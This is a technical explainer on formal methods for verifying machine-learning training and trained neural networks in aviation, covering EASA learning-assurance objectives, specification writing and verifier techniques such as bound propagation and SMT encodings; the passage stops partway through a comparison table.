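# Formal methods for verifying the machine-learning process and the models it produces

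## What does it mean to verify a learning process?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. Engineers have applied it to software and computer chips for decades, but only more recently to machine learning, in which a program sets the numbers inside a model by fitting them to data instead of a programmer writing rules. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) still described the research as extremely limited and traced most of the growing interest to makers of cars and aircraft. Aviation matters most here because a manufacturer has to convince an authority that a component is safe before it flies, and the authority wants more than a good test score.

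### How training makes a model

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Suppose a maintenance team wants to use a vibration sensor to estimate how worn a bearing is. A simple model is f(x) = w·x, where x is the sensor reading in millimetres per second, w is the only parameter, and f(x) is the estimated wear as a percentage of the bearing's life. The training data pair each old reading x with the wear y that a mechanic later measured.

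A loss function turns the mismatch between estimate and measurement into a single number. A common choice is the squared error, (w·x − y)². Training lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises as the parameter rises, and moves the parameter a little in the opposite direction:

w_new = w − η · (gradient of the loss with respect to w)

The factor η is the learning rate. If w = 8 and a pair has reading 2 and wear 20%, the model estimates 16%, which is 4 points too low, so the loss is 16. The gradient is 2·x·(w·x − y) = 2·2·(−4) = −16. With η = 0.05, one step raises w to 8.8 and the estimate to 17.6%, and lowers the loss to 5.76. After many such steps over all the pairs, w settles near the value that fits them best.

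A neural network follows the same rule with far more parameters. Each of its units, called neurons, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to the sum (most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) and passes the result on. People choose the data, the order in which the program processes it, the starting values (usually random) and settings such as the learning rate. Training then determines the final weights. The learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns the data set into finished parameters.

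### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

To assure aircraft software, developers write requirements for what it must do, trace each piece of code to a requirement, and test against the requirements until the tests have exercised all the code. Tracing reveals code that has no requirement and so may do something nobody asked for. If the tests don't reach some of the code, that points to a missing test or requirement.

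Neither check works on a learned model, as Cofer (2023) explained in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, writing from the perspective of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. If training gives the wear estimator w = 9.97, that value comes from the data, and no requirement accounts for it. In a network with a million weights, no single weight corresponds to a traceable design choice. Code coverage fails because it is too easy to achieve. The program that runs a network multiplies, adds and applies ReLU in a loop, so one input is enough to execute every line. A single test of the wear estimator covers all of its code whether w is 10 or −10, although −10 would produce a negative wear estimate for a worn-out bearing. Cofer pointed out that full coverage does not reveal unintended behaviour, missing requirements or a shortage of data.

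Training also varies from run to run, which Urban and Miné contrast with the predictability that safety-critical development requires. A trained model's guarantees are statistical and tied to its training data, so they cannot ensure an acceptable failure rate under all circumstances.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2, 2024) that existing development assurance does not fit learning processes. The paper, which covers systems that assist or team up with a human, proposes extending development assurance with "learning assurance", a set of planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. Learning assurance shifts the emphasis from the code to the data, the training and the verification of the trained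 model.

### Proof instead of sampling

A lift has a limit of 1,000 kg and a rule that at most eight people may ride at once. A tester who sends up a dozen groups without setting off the alarm has evidence about only those groups. A proof can start from the fact that nobody in the building weighs more than 120 kg. Eight people therefore weigh at most 960 kg, so no group that follows the rule can overload the lift, even if its members have never ridden together.

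The figure of 960 kg is an over-approximation because it allows for a group of eight people who all weigh 120 kg, and there may be no such group. With a limit of 1,000 kg, the calculation still proves that the lift is safe. With a limit of 900 kg, it would fail to prove this, even if the eight heaviest people in the building weighed only 790 kg together and the lift was therefore safe. Verification researchers call this kind of failure a false alarm.

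A method is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one. Multiplying the maximum weight by eight is sound but incomplete. Weighing everybody and adding up the eight heaviest is sound and complete, but it takes much longer. Multiplying the average weight by eight is unsound. With an average of 75 kg, it gives 600 kg and would pass a lift with a limit of 650 kg, even though the eight heaviest people would overload it.

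Programs raise the same trade-off in a sharper form. By Rice's theorem, a result in logic, no tool can decide correctness for every program. Urban and Miné write that a tool therefore has to give up full automation, restrict the programs it handles, or give up completeness. They treat soundness as a requirement of every formal method. One common design keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each variable. If a variable takes the values 1, 3 and 6, the tool stores "between 1 and 6" and can no longer prove that the variable is never 4. Tools that build on such approximations still have a good record on ordinary code. Astrée, for example, checks avionics programs of a few million lines for run-time errors with very few false alarms. Formal methods have been accepted as certification evidence under the aviation software standard DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 since the 2010s. For learned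 models, the question is what to prove, and about which object.

### Three objects of proof

A theorem about the learning algorithm covers every model that training could produce from some range of data sets. A theorem about the trained model covers a range of inputs to one function with fixed parameters, regardless of how those parameters were obtained. EASA excludes systems that keep learning in operation, so the trained model does not change while engineers verify it.

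Engineers then turn the trained model into the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft. They remove what only training needed, convert the file format and often change the arithmetic, for example to fixed-point numbers. The concept paper asks applicants to show that these transformations have not adversely altered the model's properties (objective IMP-06), and EASA expects this to take specific verification methods, such as formal ones. Objectives IMP-09 and IMP-10 cover stability and robustness again, this time for the inference model.

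Most of the methods that Urban and Miné reviewed apply to trained models, and only a few apply to data preparation or training.

### The properties, and how they come apart

The concept paper labels its learning management objectives "LM", and five of them cover the properties that matter here. The operational design domain (ODD) in the table is the range of conditions in which the model is meant to work.

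| Objective | What the applicant should do | Evidence EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | Verify the trained model's behaviour against the requirements | Requirements-based tests, and an analysis showing that the test cases cover all requirements |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Control of the effects of replaced data points, noise, labelling errors, random starting values, optimisation method and settings |
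| LM-12 | Verify and document the stability of the trained model over the whole ODD | Verification cases for input fluctuations such as sensor noise, in ordinary and in rare conditions |
| LM-13 | Verify and document the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions | Test cases for rare conditions such as snow or fog, for out-of-domain inputs and for adversarial inputs; formal methods as a promising addition |
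| LM-14 | Check the generalisation bounds, stated earlier under LM-04, on the test data | A record that the bounds hold |

EASA calls this a first set of usable objectives and not definitive guidance. Rulemaking has since begun with a notice of proposed amendment, which Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) covered in November. ELISA's workshop slides from June, *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), link to a draft Issue 3 that is open for comment. Researchers still use Issue 2's numbering. For example, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) maps its verification method onto LM-10 and LM-12, among others.

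**Intended behaviour (LM-10).** Suppose the wear estimator must report at least 70% wear at any reading of 8 mm/s or more, and its ODD runs from 0 to 10 mm/s. An estimator that reports 30% at every reading is unaffected by sensor noise. If the learning algorithm always returns this estimator, changes in the training data don't affect the result either. Both the estimator and the algorithm are then completely stable, but the estimator violates the requirement at every reading from 8 to 10 mm/s.

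**Learning algorithm stability** (LM-11) means, in EASA's glossary, that the model "does not change a lot" when someone perturbs the training data. Suppose the estimator f(x) = w·x is trained on three pairs, with readings of 2, 4 and 6 and wear of 20, 40 and 60%. The best fit under squared error is w = 10. If the mechanic writes 90 instead of 60 for the last pair, the best fit becomes 13.2, and the estimate at a reading of 5 rises from 50% to 66%. Both models respond smoothly to their input, so nobody could find the instability by inspecting just one of them, because it lies in the training procedure. With a hundred copies of each pair in the training data, the same single error would move w only to about 10.03.

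A proof needs a number, which "a lot" does not provide. Another objective, LM-02, requires the applicant to set the stability metrics and their acceptable levels. The applicant must therefore decide how many data points may change and by how much, and whether to compare the resulting models by their parameters or by their outputs. The glossary mentions only changes to the training data, but the anticipated evidence also covers random starting values and settings, so an analysis could satisfy the glossary's definition without covering everything the evidence is expected to address.

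**Trained model stability (LM-12).** Here EASA gives a formula. For inputs x and x′,

‖x′ − x‖ < δ implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

In words, if two inputs differ by less than δ, the outputs differ by less than ε. The estimator with w = 10 passes easily, because sensor noise of up to 0.2 mm/s shifts the estimate by at most 2 points at any reading. An estimator that reports 20% below a reading of 5 and 80% from 5 upwards is much less stable, since noise around 5 can change its output by 60 points. Yet the learning algorithm that produces this step may well be stable, if changing a data point doesn't move the step. So either kind of stability can occur without the other.

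LM-12 is demanding because it covers the whole ODD. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so knowing that slope is enough. A neural network's output changes sharply with the input in some regions and gradually in others, so a proof about the surroundings of one input (local robustness) does not extend to the next.

**Robustness (LM-13).** Adverse conditions include edge cases, where one condition takes a rare value, and corner cases, where several do at once. They also include inputs from outside the ODD and adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause a large error. The estimator with w = 10 satisfies the stability formula across its domain. But if the sensor mount works loose and the reading climbs to 14 mm/s, the estimator outputs 140% wear. That output is useless even though the estimator is stable, and a robust design would flag the reading.

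Under objective LM-13, EASA calls formal methods promising but cautions that current research appears to limit them to local evaluations. It outlines a modest use in which optimisation tools search for inputs that defeat the model, as an adversary would, and developers add those inputs to the data and retrain. The resulting counterexamples are valuable, but a search that finds none proves that none exist only if the tool covers every input in the region.

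**Generalisation bounds (LM-14).** The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error on new data from the same source. A generalisation bound guarantees that this gap is below g with probability above 1 − p over the random draw of the training set. An estimator that stores the measured wear for every training reading, and reports zero for any other reading, has a large gap because it makes no error on the training data and large errors on new data. The estimator that always reports 30% has a small gap on any reasonably large data set, because it does as badly on new data as on the training data. A small gap therefore means only that the training error is a reliable estimate of the error on new data.

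A generalisation bound also differs from LM-12 in logical form. The stability of a trained model is a claim about every input, so one counterexample refutes it. A generalisation bound concerns average error and holds with some probability, so it can be true of a model that fails badly on a particular input.

### One word, several properties

Authors outside EASA use these terms differently. In the machine-learning literature that Urban and Miné review, "robustness" usually means that no small change to a given input alters the output in a forbidden way. This is close to EASA's "trained model stability", but for one input at a time. Cofer links stability to disturbances around the training points and to adversarial inputs, which EASA treats under robustness. He reserves "robustness" for inputs near the boundary of the ODD, by analogy with the abnormal-input tests of DO-178C, and "generalisation"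 for inputs that lie inside the ODD between training points. EASA's own usage has changed too. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an earlier report by the agency and the company Daedalean, in which "algorithm robustness" concerned the training data and "model robustness" concerned the input. A published "robustness proof" may therefore count towards LM-12 but contribute little to LM-13, and only its mathematical statement will show which objective it supports.

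### The ForMuLA project

EASA and Collins Aerospace examined the use of formal methods for these objectives in a joint project, Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), which reported in April 2023. According to EASA, the report covers the objectives on both learning algorithm stability and trained model stability, as set out in the first issue of the concept paper and refined in the draft of the second. The partners were to survey the available techniques and their limits, find efficient ways of applying them, and identify those that could serve as means of compliance, the kinds of evidence an authority would accept. According to Cofer, the project also aimed to position Collins as a technology leader in the area.

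EASA's project page, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, lists achievements concerning the stability of models, their robustness and their compliance with intended behaviour, with a demonstration on a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings. It lists none concerning the stability of learning algorithms, which was half of the original question. Newcomb and Ochoa's *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* reviews 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and still lists integration with the training process among the field's persistent gaps.

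## How can intended behaviour be stated so that it can be proved?

Suppose the makers of a bearing monitor require that small measurement errors not change its estimate much. Once they put numbers on "small" and "much", the requirement becomes a specification, a mathematical statement precise enough to prove or refute.

Most specifications for trained models have the form given in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025):

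for every input x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The condition P picks out the inputs to which the requirement applies, f is the model, and Q is the condition on its output. For example, if the wear estimator must report at least 70% for any reading x from 8 to 10 mm/s, then P is 8 ≤ x ≤ 10 and Q is f(x) ≥ 70. A verifier is a program that tries to refute the specification by finding a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, or to prove it by showing that no counterexample exists. The specification places no limits on the model's output for inputs outside P.

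### Stability, monotonicity and an aircraft rule

Local stability concerns the surroundings of one chosen input x. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, sets it out for a research prototype that predicts stresses in an aircraft from the loads on it. Every input may vary by 5% of its value, which gives a box of possible inputs around x, and the output must stay between a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x). For any input z in the box, let

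g(z) = max( f(z) − u(x), l(x) − f(z) )

This number is positive exactly when the output is outside its limits, so the property holds if the largest value of g in the box is zero or less. For the wear estimator f(x) = 10x and a reading of 4 mm/s, the box runs from 3.8 to 4.2 and the outputs from 38% to 42%. With a tolerance of 3 points, the limits are 37% and 43%, the largest g is −1, and the property holds. At a reading of 8, the outputs run from 76% to 84%, the limits are 77% and 83%, and the property fails, although the estimator is the same straight line. At a reading of 0, the box shrinks to a single point and any model passes. A percentage range for the input fits poorly with a fixed tolerance for the output, and a proof does not correct that mismatch.

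Monotonicity concerns the direction of change. Let r(x) be a bearing's predicted remaining life in hours at vibration x, where more wear means more vibration. More wear should never lengthen the predicted life:

x ≤ x′ ⇒ r(x′) ≤ r(x)

A predictor that gives 600 hours at 4.0 mm/s and 610 hours at 4.2 mm/s violates this. It could still be stable, since ten hours may be well within the tolerance.

An input–output rule fixes ranges for the inputs and a condition on the output, without reference to any data point. The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers tried replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small neural networks. Each network gives a score to five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the lowest score wins. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier, defines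 ten rules for these networks. Rule φ3 covers an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching:

| Input | Condition in φ3 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | about 460 to 550 metres |
| Angle to the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | within 3.4° of straight ahead |
| Intruder's relative heading | at least 3.10 radians | within 2.4° of head-on, on one side |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second | about 300 metres per second |
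| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second | about 290 metres per second |

For all such inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. If "clear of conflict" scores 40 and "weak left" scores 35, the rule holds whatever the other three scores are. φ3 therefore requires a turn but does not specify its direction.

The formula is also narrower than the English sentence. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder at −3.12 radians is little more than one degree off head-on, yet φ3 doesn't cover it. Rule φ2 was too strict and needed correcting. It forbids the networks from ranking "clear of conflict" worst when the intruder is distant and much slower. *Reluplex* reports violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory.

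*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a remaining-useful-life benchmark, contributed by Collins Aerospace, that includes all three kinds of property. The benchmark's stability properties change between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%, and its monotonicity properties shift them by 5% to 20%. Its "if-then" rules require the predicted life to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

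### Local proofs and the space between them

A local property covers the inputs near one given input, while a global property covers the whole operational design domain, as EASA's LM-12 requires. Engineers nevertheless tend to prove local properties, mainly because proving global ones takes more resources.

Local proofs add up to a global one if their boxes cover the domain. For the wear estimator, 24 boxes, each extending 5% either side of its centre, cover all readings from 1 to 10 mm/s. A model with five such inputs needs 24⁵ boxes, about eight million, and one with 16 inputs needs more than 10²². Verifying the whole domain as a single region replaces the many boxes with one very hard problem. *Reluplex* timed out on φ7, a rule that spans nearly the full range of inputs.

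In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) applied the usual workaround to Collins's life estimator by replacing each global property with a set of local ones at the points of the test data set, which they describe as representative. In a footnote, they leave to future work both empirical evidence that the replacement is feasible and analytical bounds on the error it introduces.

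Proofs that cover only boxes around test readings can miss errors between those boxes. Suppose the readings are 1, 2, 3, ..., 9 mm/s and each box extends 5% either side of its reading. The nine boxes cover 4.5 of the 10 mm/s in the domain. The box around 5 ends at 5.25 and the next begins at 5.7, so an estimator that drops to 0% between 5.4 and 5.6 passes all nine proofs. If the estimator takes more inputs, the uncovered share of the domain quickly approaches 100%.

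Most of the uncovered space holds combinations of readings that no real bearing produces, and only the inputs the model will actually receive matter. If the test points come from the same source as those inputs, and 950 out of 1,000 pass, then roughly 95% of future inputs should also have stable surroundings. But this is a statistical estimate based on proofs about individual points, and it is weakest for rare conditions, which LM-12 explicitly includes and for which test points are scarce.

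Global proofs are feasible for some small systems. Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark, cersyve, whose safety properties must hold at every point of a bounded state space. Its control tasks have two to six state variables.

### Properties that compare two runs

Monotonicity relates two outputs of the same model, but the general form above includes only one. The local version fixes the first input, so its output is known. If x is 4 mm/s and r(x) is, say, 600 hours, then an increase of up to 20% in x gives a specification in the general form: 4 ≤ x′ ≤ 4.8 ⇒ r(x′) ≤ 600. In the global version both inputs vary, so neither output is known in advance.

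The remedy is to pair two copies of the network with the same parameters, one receiving x and the other x′. The input condition is x ≤ x′, and an added output computes r(x′) − r(x), which must never be positive. The pair behaves like one larger model, so the general form applies to it. The same construction works for LM-12's formula, with the input condition "x and x′ differ by less than δ".

Pairing helps only if the verifier keeps track of how the copies relate. Suppose r(x) = 1000 − 100x and both readings lie between 4 and 5. If the verifier bounds each copy separately, it gets 500 to 600 hours for both, so the bounds on r(x′) − r(x) are −100 and +100, and the proof fails. The proof succeeds if the verifier tracks the inputs through both copies and computes the difference as −100·(x′ − x), which can't be positive when x ≤ x′.

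Verifiers read a verification problem from two files. One holds the network, and the other states conditions on the network's inputs and outputs in a text format called VNN-LIB. The conditions describe a violation of the property, so the answer "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds.

Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format assumed a single network, so users who needed several copies of a network had to merge them into one file themselves. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that merging stops a verifier from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the merged file is no longer the model that will run. Their version lets users declare that one network is "equal to" another, or that two networks have the same structure but different weights. The second option is useful for comparing a model before and after a change to its arithmetic.

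### Nobody can write down "contains a pedestrian"

Every specification so far relied on inputs that are meaningful individually, such as a distance of 1,500 feet. The brightness of a single pixel tells us almost nothing about what an image shows, so it is hard to state requirements in terms of pixels. Cofer gives requirements and size as the reasons perception is the hardest use of machine learning to verify. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) argues that writing a proper specification over inputs like pixels is no easier than programming the task by hand. A formula that picked out exactly the images containing a pedestrian would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, which would make training one unnecessary.

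Researchers therefore let labelled data stand in for the definition. They take a photograph x that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and require the same answer for every image in which no pixel differs by more than ε:

for every image z: (no pixel of z differs from x by more than ε) ⇒ f(z) = "pedestrian"

The word's meaning comes entirely from the label on x. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) noted that verification was still mainly limited to invariance properties like this one. The 2026 competition covers a wider range, including constraints on power grids and the stability of controllers, but most of its image benchmarks still bound the change in each pixel.

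One robustness specification covers a neighbourhood, or box, around an image, in which each colour value may change by up to 1/255, a single brightness level. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the number of distinct images in the box has more than 1,400 digits, and a person could hardly tell any of them apart. But if a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel to the left against a pale wall, the pixels at the edge of the coat may change by 170 levels, which puts the new image far outside the box. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes these neighbourhoods as a tiny region of the input data, though a fair test bed for robustness.

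### Substitutes for the missing formula

One proposal is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. *Generate and Verify* (2020) joins the perception network to a decoder, a function that turns a scene's configuration into an image, so that the verifier can work with configurations. If the proof fails, the verifier generally returns a configuration, and the decoder uses it to produce the image that the network gets wrong.

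A benchmark in the 2026 competition states intended behaviour in terms of position for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A generator draws the camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The generator and controller together therefore have four inputs with clear ranges instead of the pixels of an image, which makes a condition such as "left of the centre line" easy to write. The proof holds only for images that the generator can draw, so the method assumes that these include what the camera will see and match the stated position. For example, if the generator never learned to draw puddles, the proof does not cover a taxiway with puddles.

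A second trained network can also replace the formula. In the example from *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a network g learns to recognise stop signs, and the specification requires the network under test to respond whenever g finds one. This assumes that g is right. If g misses a sign, the input condition is false and the specification holds whatever the other network does. The paper therefore calls it crucial to train g on different data, so that the two networks don't share systematic errors. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) also learned the input condition from data, but attached it near the output of the network under test, which Audi had built to choose a car's next waypoint. This makes the verification problem smaller, but the learned condition is less independent of the network under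 test.

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) write specifications in terms of ordinary concepts. For example, they require the concept "wheels" to be stronger than "ears" in any image that a classifier labels "truck". They measure a concept's strength with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that represents pictures and text as vectors in one space. A concept is stronger when its vector is closer in direction to the image's vector. If the similarity is 0.24 for "wheels" and 0.19 for "ears", the rule holds for that image.

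This method assumes that CLIP's direction for "wheels" corresponds to what people mean by wheels, which the researchers checked statistically. It also assumes that a fitted linear map with an offset can translate the classifier's internal vectors into CLIP's. The fit minimises the average error over a set of training images, so the translation may be poor for any particular image. The rule also concerns the reasons for an answer more than its correctness, so the classifier still satisfies it when it calls a bus with visible wheels a truck.

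Specifications can also come from the trained network. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* proposes using neuron activation patterns, which record which neurons are on and which are off. If pedestrian images always switch on neurons 1 and 3 and switch off neuron 4, while neuron 2 varies, the specification is that every input with this pattern gets the label "pedestrian". The set of inputs that share a pattern can extend much further than a pixel box and needs no hand-written definition. The method assumes that the pattern captures the class rather than something that often appears with it. If the network has learned to label images "pedestrian" because they contain pavements, the pattern will describe pavements and the proof will still succeed.

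Methods that use an outside model, such as a separately trained network or CLIP, are arguably better tests because the outside model's output can differ from that of the model under test. But none of these methods proves a statement about pedestrians or stop signs themselves. The theorem is always about a learned stand-in, and only testing can show how good the stand-in is.

### Keeping the rule and still colliding

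Even when every input has a clear meaning, a system can satisfy its specification and still allow the outcome the specification was meant to prevent. *Reluplex* proved φ3 for all 42 ACAS Xu networks to which the rule applies. φ3 requires a turn when the two aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at about 1,900 feet per second, which is less than a second before they meet. The strongest advisory turns the aircraft by 3° per second, which moves it sideways by about 30 feet in that second. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet at the same altitude, so any turn made at that point is too late to prevent one.

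φ3 constrains one advisory at a time, but safety also depends on earlier advisories and on how the aircraft moved between them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters, working backwards from near-collisions to the states they could have started from. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight and an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately. Even so, they found encounters in which the aircraft start more than 60,000 feet apart and the networks fail to prevent a near mid-air collision.

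## How is a property of a trained network proved?

Rule φ3, which *Reluplex* proved for the ACAS Xu networks, covers infinitely many encounters. The networks cannot be run on each one, so verifiers reason about whole sets of inputs at once. Some compute limits that the output cannot exceed. Others express the network and the property as equations and inequalities, and show that a violation would contradict them. The strongest tools combine both methods.

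A network with two neurons is enough to show how each method works:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1

The second neuron outputs zero when x is at most 0.5, so y = x. When x is larger, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The output therefore rises from 0 to 0.5 and stays there, so both "y is at least −0.1" and "y is at most 0.6" are true. The methods differ in whether they can prove these two properties and in how much computation they need.

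### What the answers mean

The file given to a verifier describes a violation of the property, so "unsat" means the property is verified and "sat" means the verifier has found a counterexample. "Unknown" or a timeout means it reached neither conclusion.

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues required the input to lie exactly within the allowed range and recomputed the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the recomputed output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

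Running the network once can't confirm a "verified" answer, so what the answer establishes depends on the method. If the method is sound and the verifier has no bugs, the property holds for every input in the specified range. But SobolBox, one of the competing tools, samples inputs, searches for the extremes of the output, and answers "unsat" (verified) if the output range it found contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound, because the true output range may be wider.

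A verifier's answer of "unknown" doesn't show whether the network has the property. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested a verifier on 200 images of handwritten digits, allowing every pixel to change by up to 30% of the brightness scale. The network misclassified 47 of the images, either unaltered or after an attack. The verifier proved the network robust on 141 of the others and left 12 undecided, and the network may be robust on all, some or none of those 12.

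### Intervals

Bound propagation means computing, layer by layer, limits that the true values cannot exceed. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, keeps one lower and one upper limit for each neuron. In the example:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | 1 |
| x − 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| y | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

These limits are correct but too wide to prove either property. The output y could equal 1 only if x were 1 in the first neuron and at most 0.5 in the second. That is impossible because both neurons receive the same x, but the intervals do not record this.

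Splitting the input range at 0.5 helps. On the lower half, the second neuron outputs zero and y lies between 0 and 0.5. On the upper half, the first neuron lies between 0.5 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 and 1. This verifies "y is at least −0.1", since y is never negative on either half, but "y is at most 0.6" remains unproved because the upper limit is 1.

More cuts would eventually prove this too. On a piece of the upper half with width w, intervals give an upper limit of 0.5 + w, so five pieces of width 0.1 are enough. It is also true that y is at most 0.5, but no number of cuts would prove it, because 0.5 + w is always more than 0.5. Keeping x in the formula works better. On the upper half, both neurons pass their inputs on unchanged, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which proves both statements.

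### Linear relaxation

Keeping x in the formula is easy if each neuron is either on (its input is never negative) or off (its input is never positive). But on the full range from 0 to 1, the second neuron is neither on nor off, because its input z = x − 0.5 runs from −0.5 to 0.5. ReLU bends at 0, so no single straight line matches it over this range.

A linear relaxation encloses the graph between straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the neuron's output h satisfies

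h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

The last line joins the two ends of the graph. Together, the three conditions define a triangle. This triangle is an over-approximation because it contains every pair of z and h that can occur and some that cannot.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that bounds each neuron's output with one upper and one lower line. For an undecided ReLU, the lower line gives h ≥ α·z, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each layer's neurons with their lines until only the inputs remain. To find a lower limit on the output, it uses the lower line for neurons with a positive weight and the upper line for neurons with a negative weight. The method also works for smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which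 can be bounded by straight lines too.

In the example, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so the upper line is h ≤ 0.5·(x − 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5x. The first neuron is on, so y = x − h. The lower limit on y uses the largest possible h:

y ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x ≥ 0

This proves "y is at least −0.1" without any cut. The upper limit uses the smallest possible h:

y ≤ x − α·(x − 0.5)

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. This upper bound proves that y is at most 0.6 if α is at least 0.8. For example, α = 1 gives a bound of 0.5, which is sufficient, while α = 0 gives a bound of 1, which is too weak.

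A later version, α-CROWN, finds good slopes by gradient steps, much as training finds good weights. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so the search can stop at any time without endangering soundness. A poor choice only makes the limit looser, but a looser limit can leave many properties unproved. On the 200 digit images, plain CROWN proved 2 robust, while the verifier of Wang and colleagues proved 141.

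### Zonotopes and abstract interpretation

Other verifiers push a set of values forwards through the network. One such set, a zonotope, describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. In the example, x = 0.5 + 0.5e, so the second neuron's input is z = 0.5e. Because e appears in both neurons, its effects can partly cancel, which intervals do not allow.

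The undecided ReLU adds a new unknown d. Its output lies in a band between two parallel lines, 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.25, so h = 0.25e + 0.125 + 0.125d. Subtracting this from x gives

y = 0.375 + 0.25e − 0.125d

This lies between 0 and 0.75, which proves "y is at least −0.1" but not "y is at most 0.6".

Intervals and zonotopes are both instances of abstract interpretation, a theory from the late 1970s that Urban and Miné credit to Cousot and Cousot. The analysis runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. Each step must return a description that contains every value the real step could produce. If every step does this, the final description contains every possible output, so the method is sound. Richer descriptions give tighter limits but take longer to compute.

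The verifiers nnenum and NNV use star sets, which add linear conditions on the unknowns. With star sets, a verifier can treat the two sides of a kink separately and describe the result exactly, so NNV can return the complete set of inputs that violate a property. For the false property "y is at most 0.4", that set would be every x above 0.4.

### Exact encodings

The relaxations so far are sound but incomplete. Exact methods keep the kink and ask whether a violation is possible. For "y is at most 0.6", the question is whether any numbers satisfy all of these conditions:

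0 ≤ x ≤ 1,  h = ReLU(x − 0.5),  y = x − h,  y > 0.6

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) decides whether a formula that mixes logical alternatives with arithmetic has a solution. *Reluplex* is an SMT solver that extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for systems of linear inequalities. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex temporarily allows the input and output of a ReLU to be inconsistent and corrects them as it searches for a solution.

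The solver might start from x = 1, h = 0 and y = 1, which satisfies everything except the ReLU condition, since the neuron's input is 0.5 and h must therefore be 0.5. Repairing h lowers y to 0.5, which breaks y > 0.6. If such repairs keep failing, the solver splits the neuron into its two cases. With the neuron off, x is at most 0.5 and y = x. With the neuron on, y = 0.5. Both cases contradict y > 0.6, so the solver returns "unsat" and the property is verified. In many problems most neurons never need a split, which makes the method practical. The method's successor, Marabou, also belongs to the SMT family.

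Mixed-integer programming expresses the same two cases with a switch δ, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·δ,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

The third condition forces h to zero when δ = 0, and the second and fourth force h to equal z when δ = 1. A general-purpose optimiser then maximises y and finds 0.5. If δ may also take values between 0 and 1, the four conditions allow exactly the triangle of the linear relaxation. The optimiser usually solves this easier problem first and then forces the switches to 0 or 1, so it needs less work when l and u are tight.

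All the methods in the table below are sound. The entries are for x from 0 to 1, without splitting that range.

| Method | Limits on y | y ≥ −0.1 | y ≤ 0.6 | Complete for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 to 1 | unknown | unknown | no |
| Zonotope | 0 to 0.75 | verified | unknown | no |
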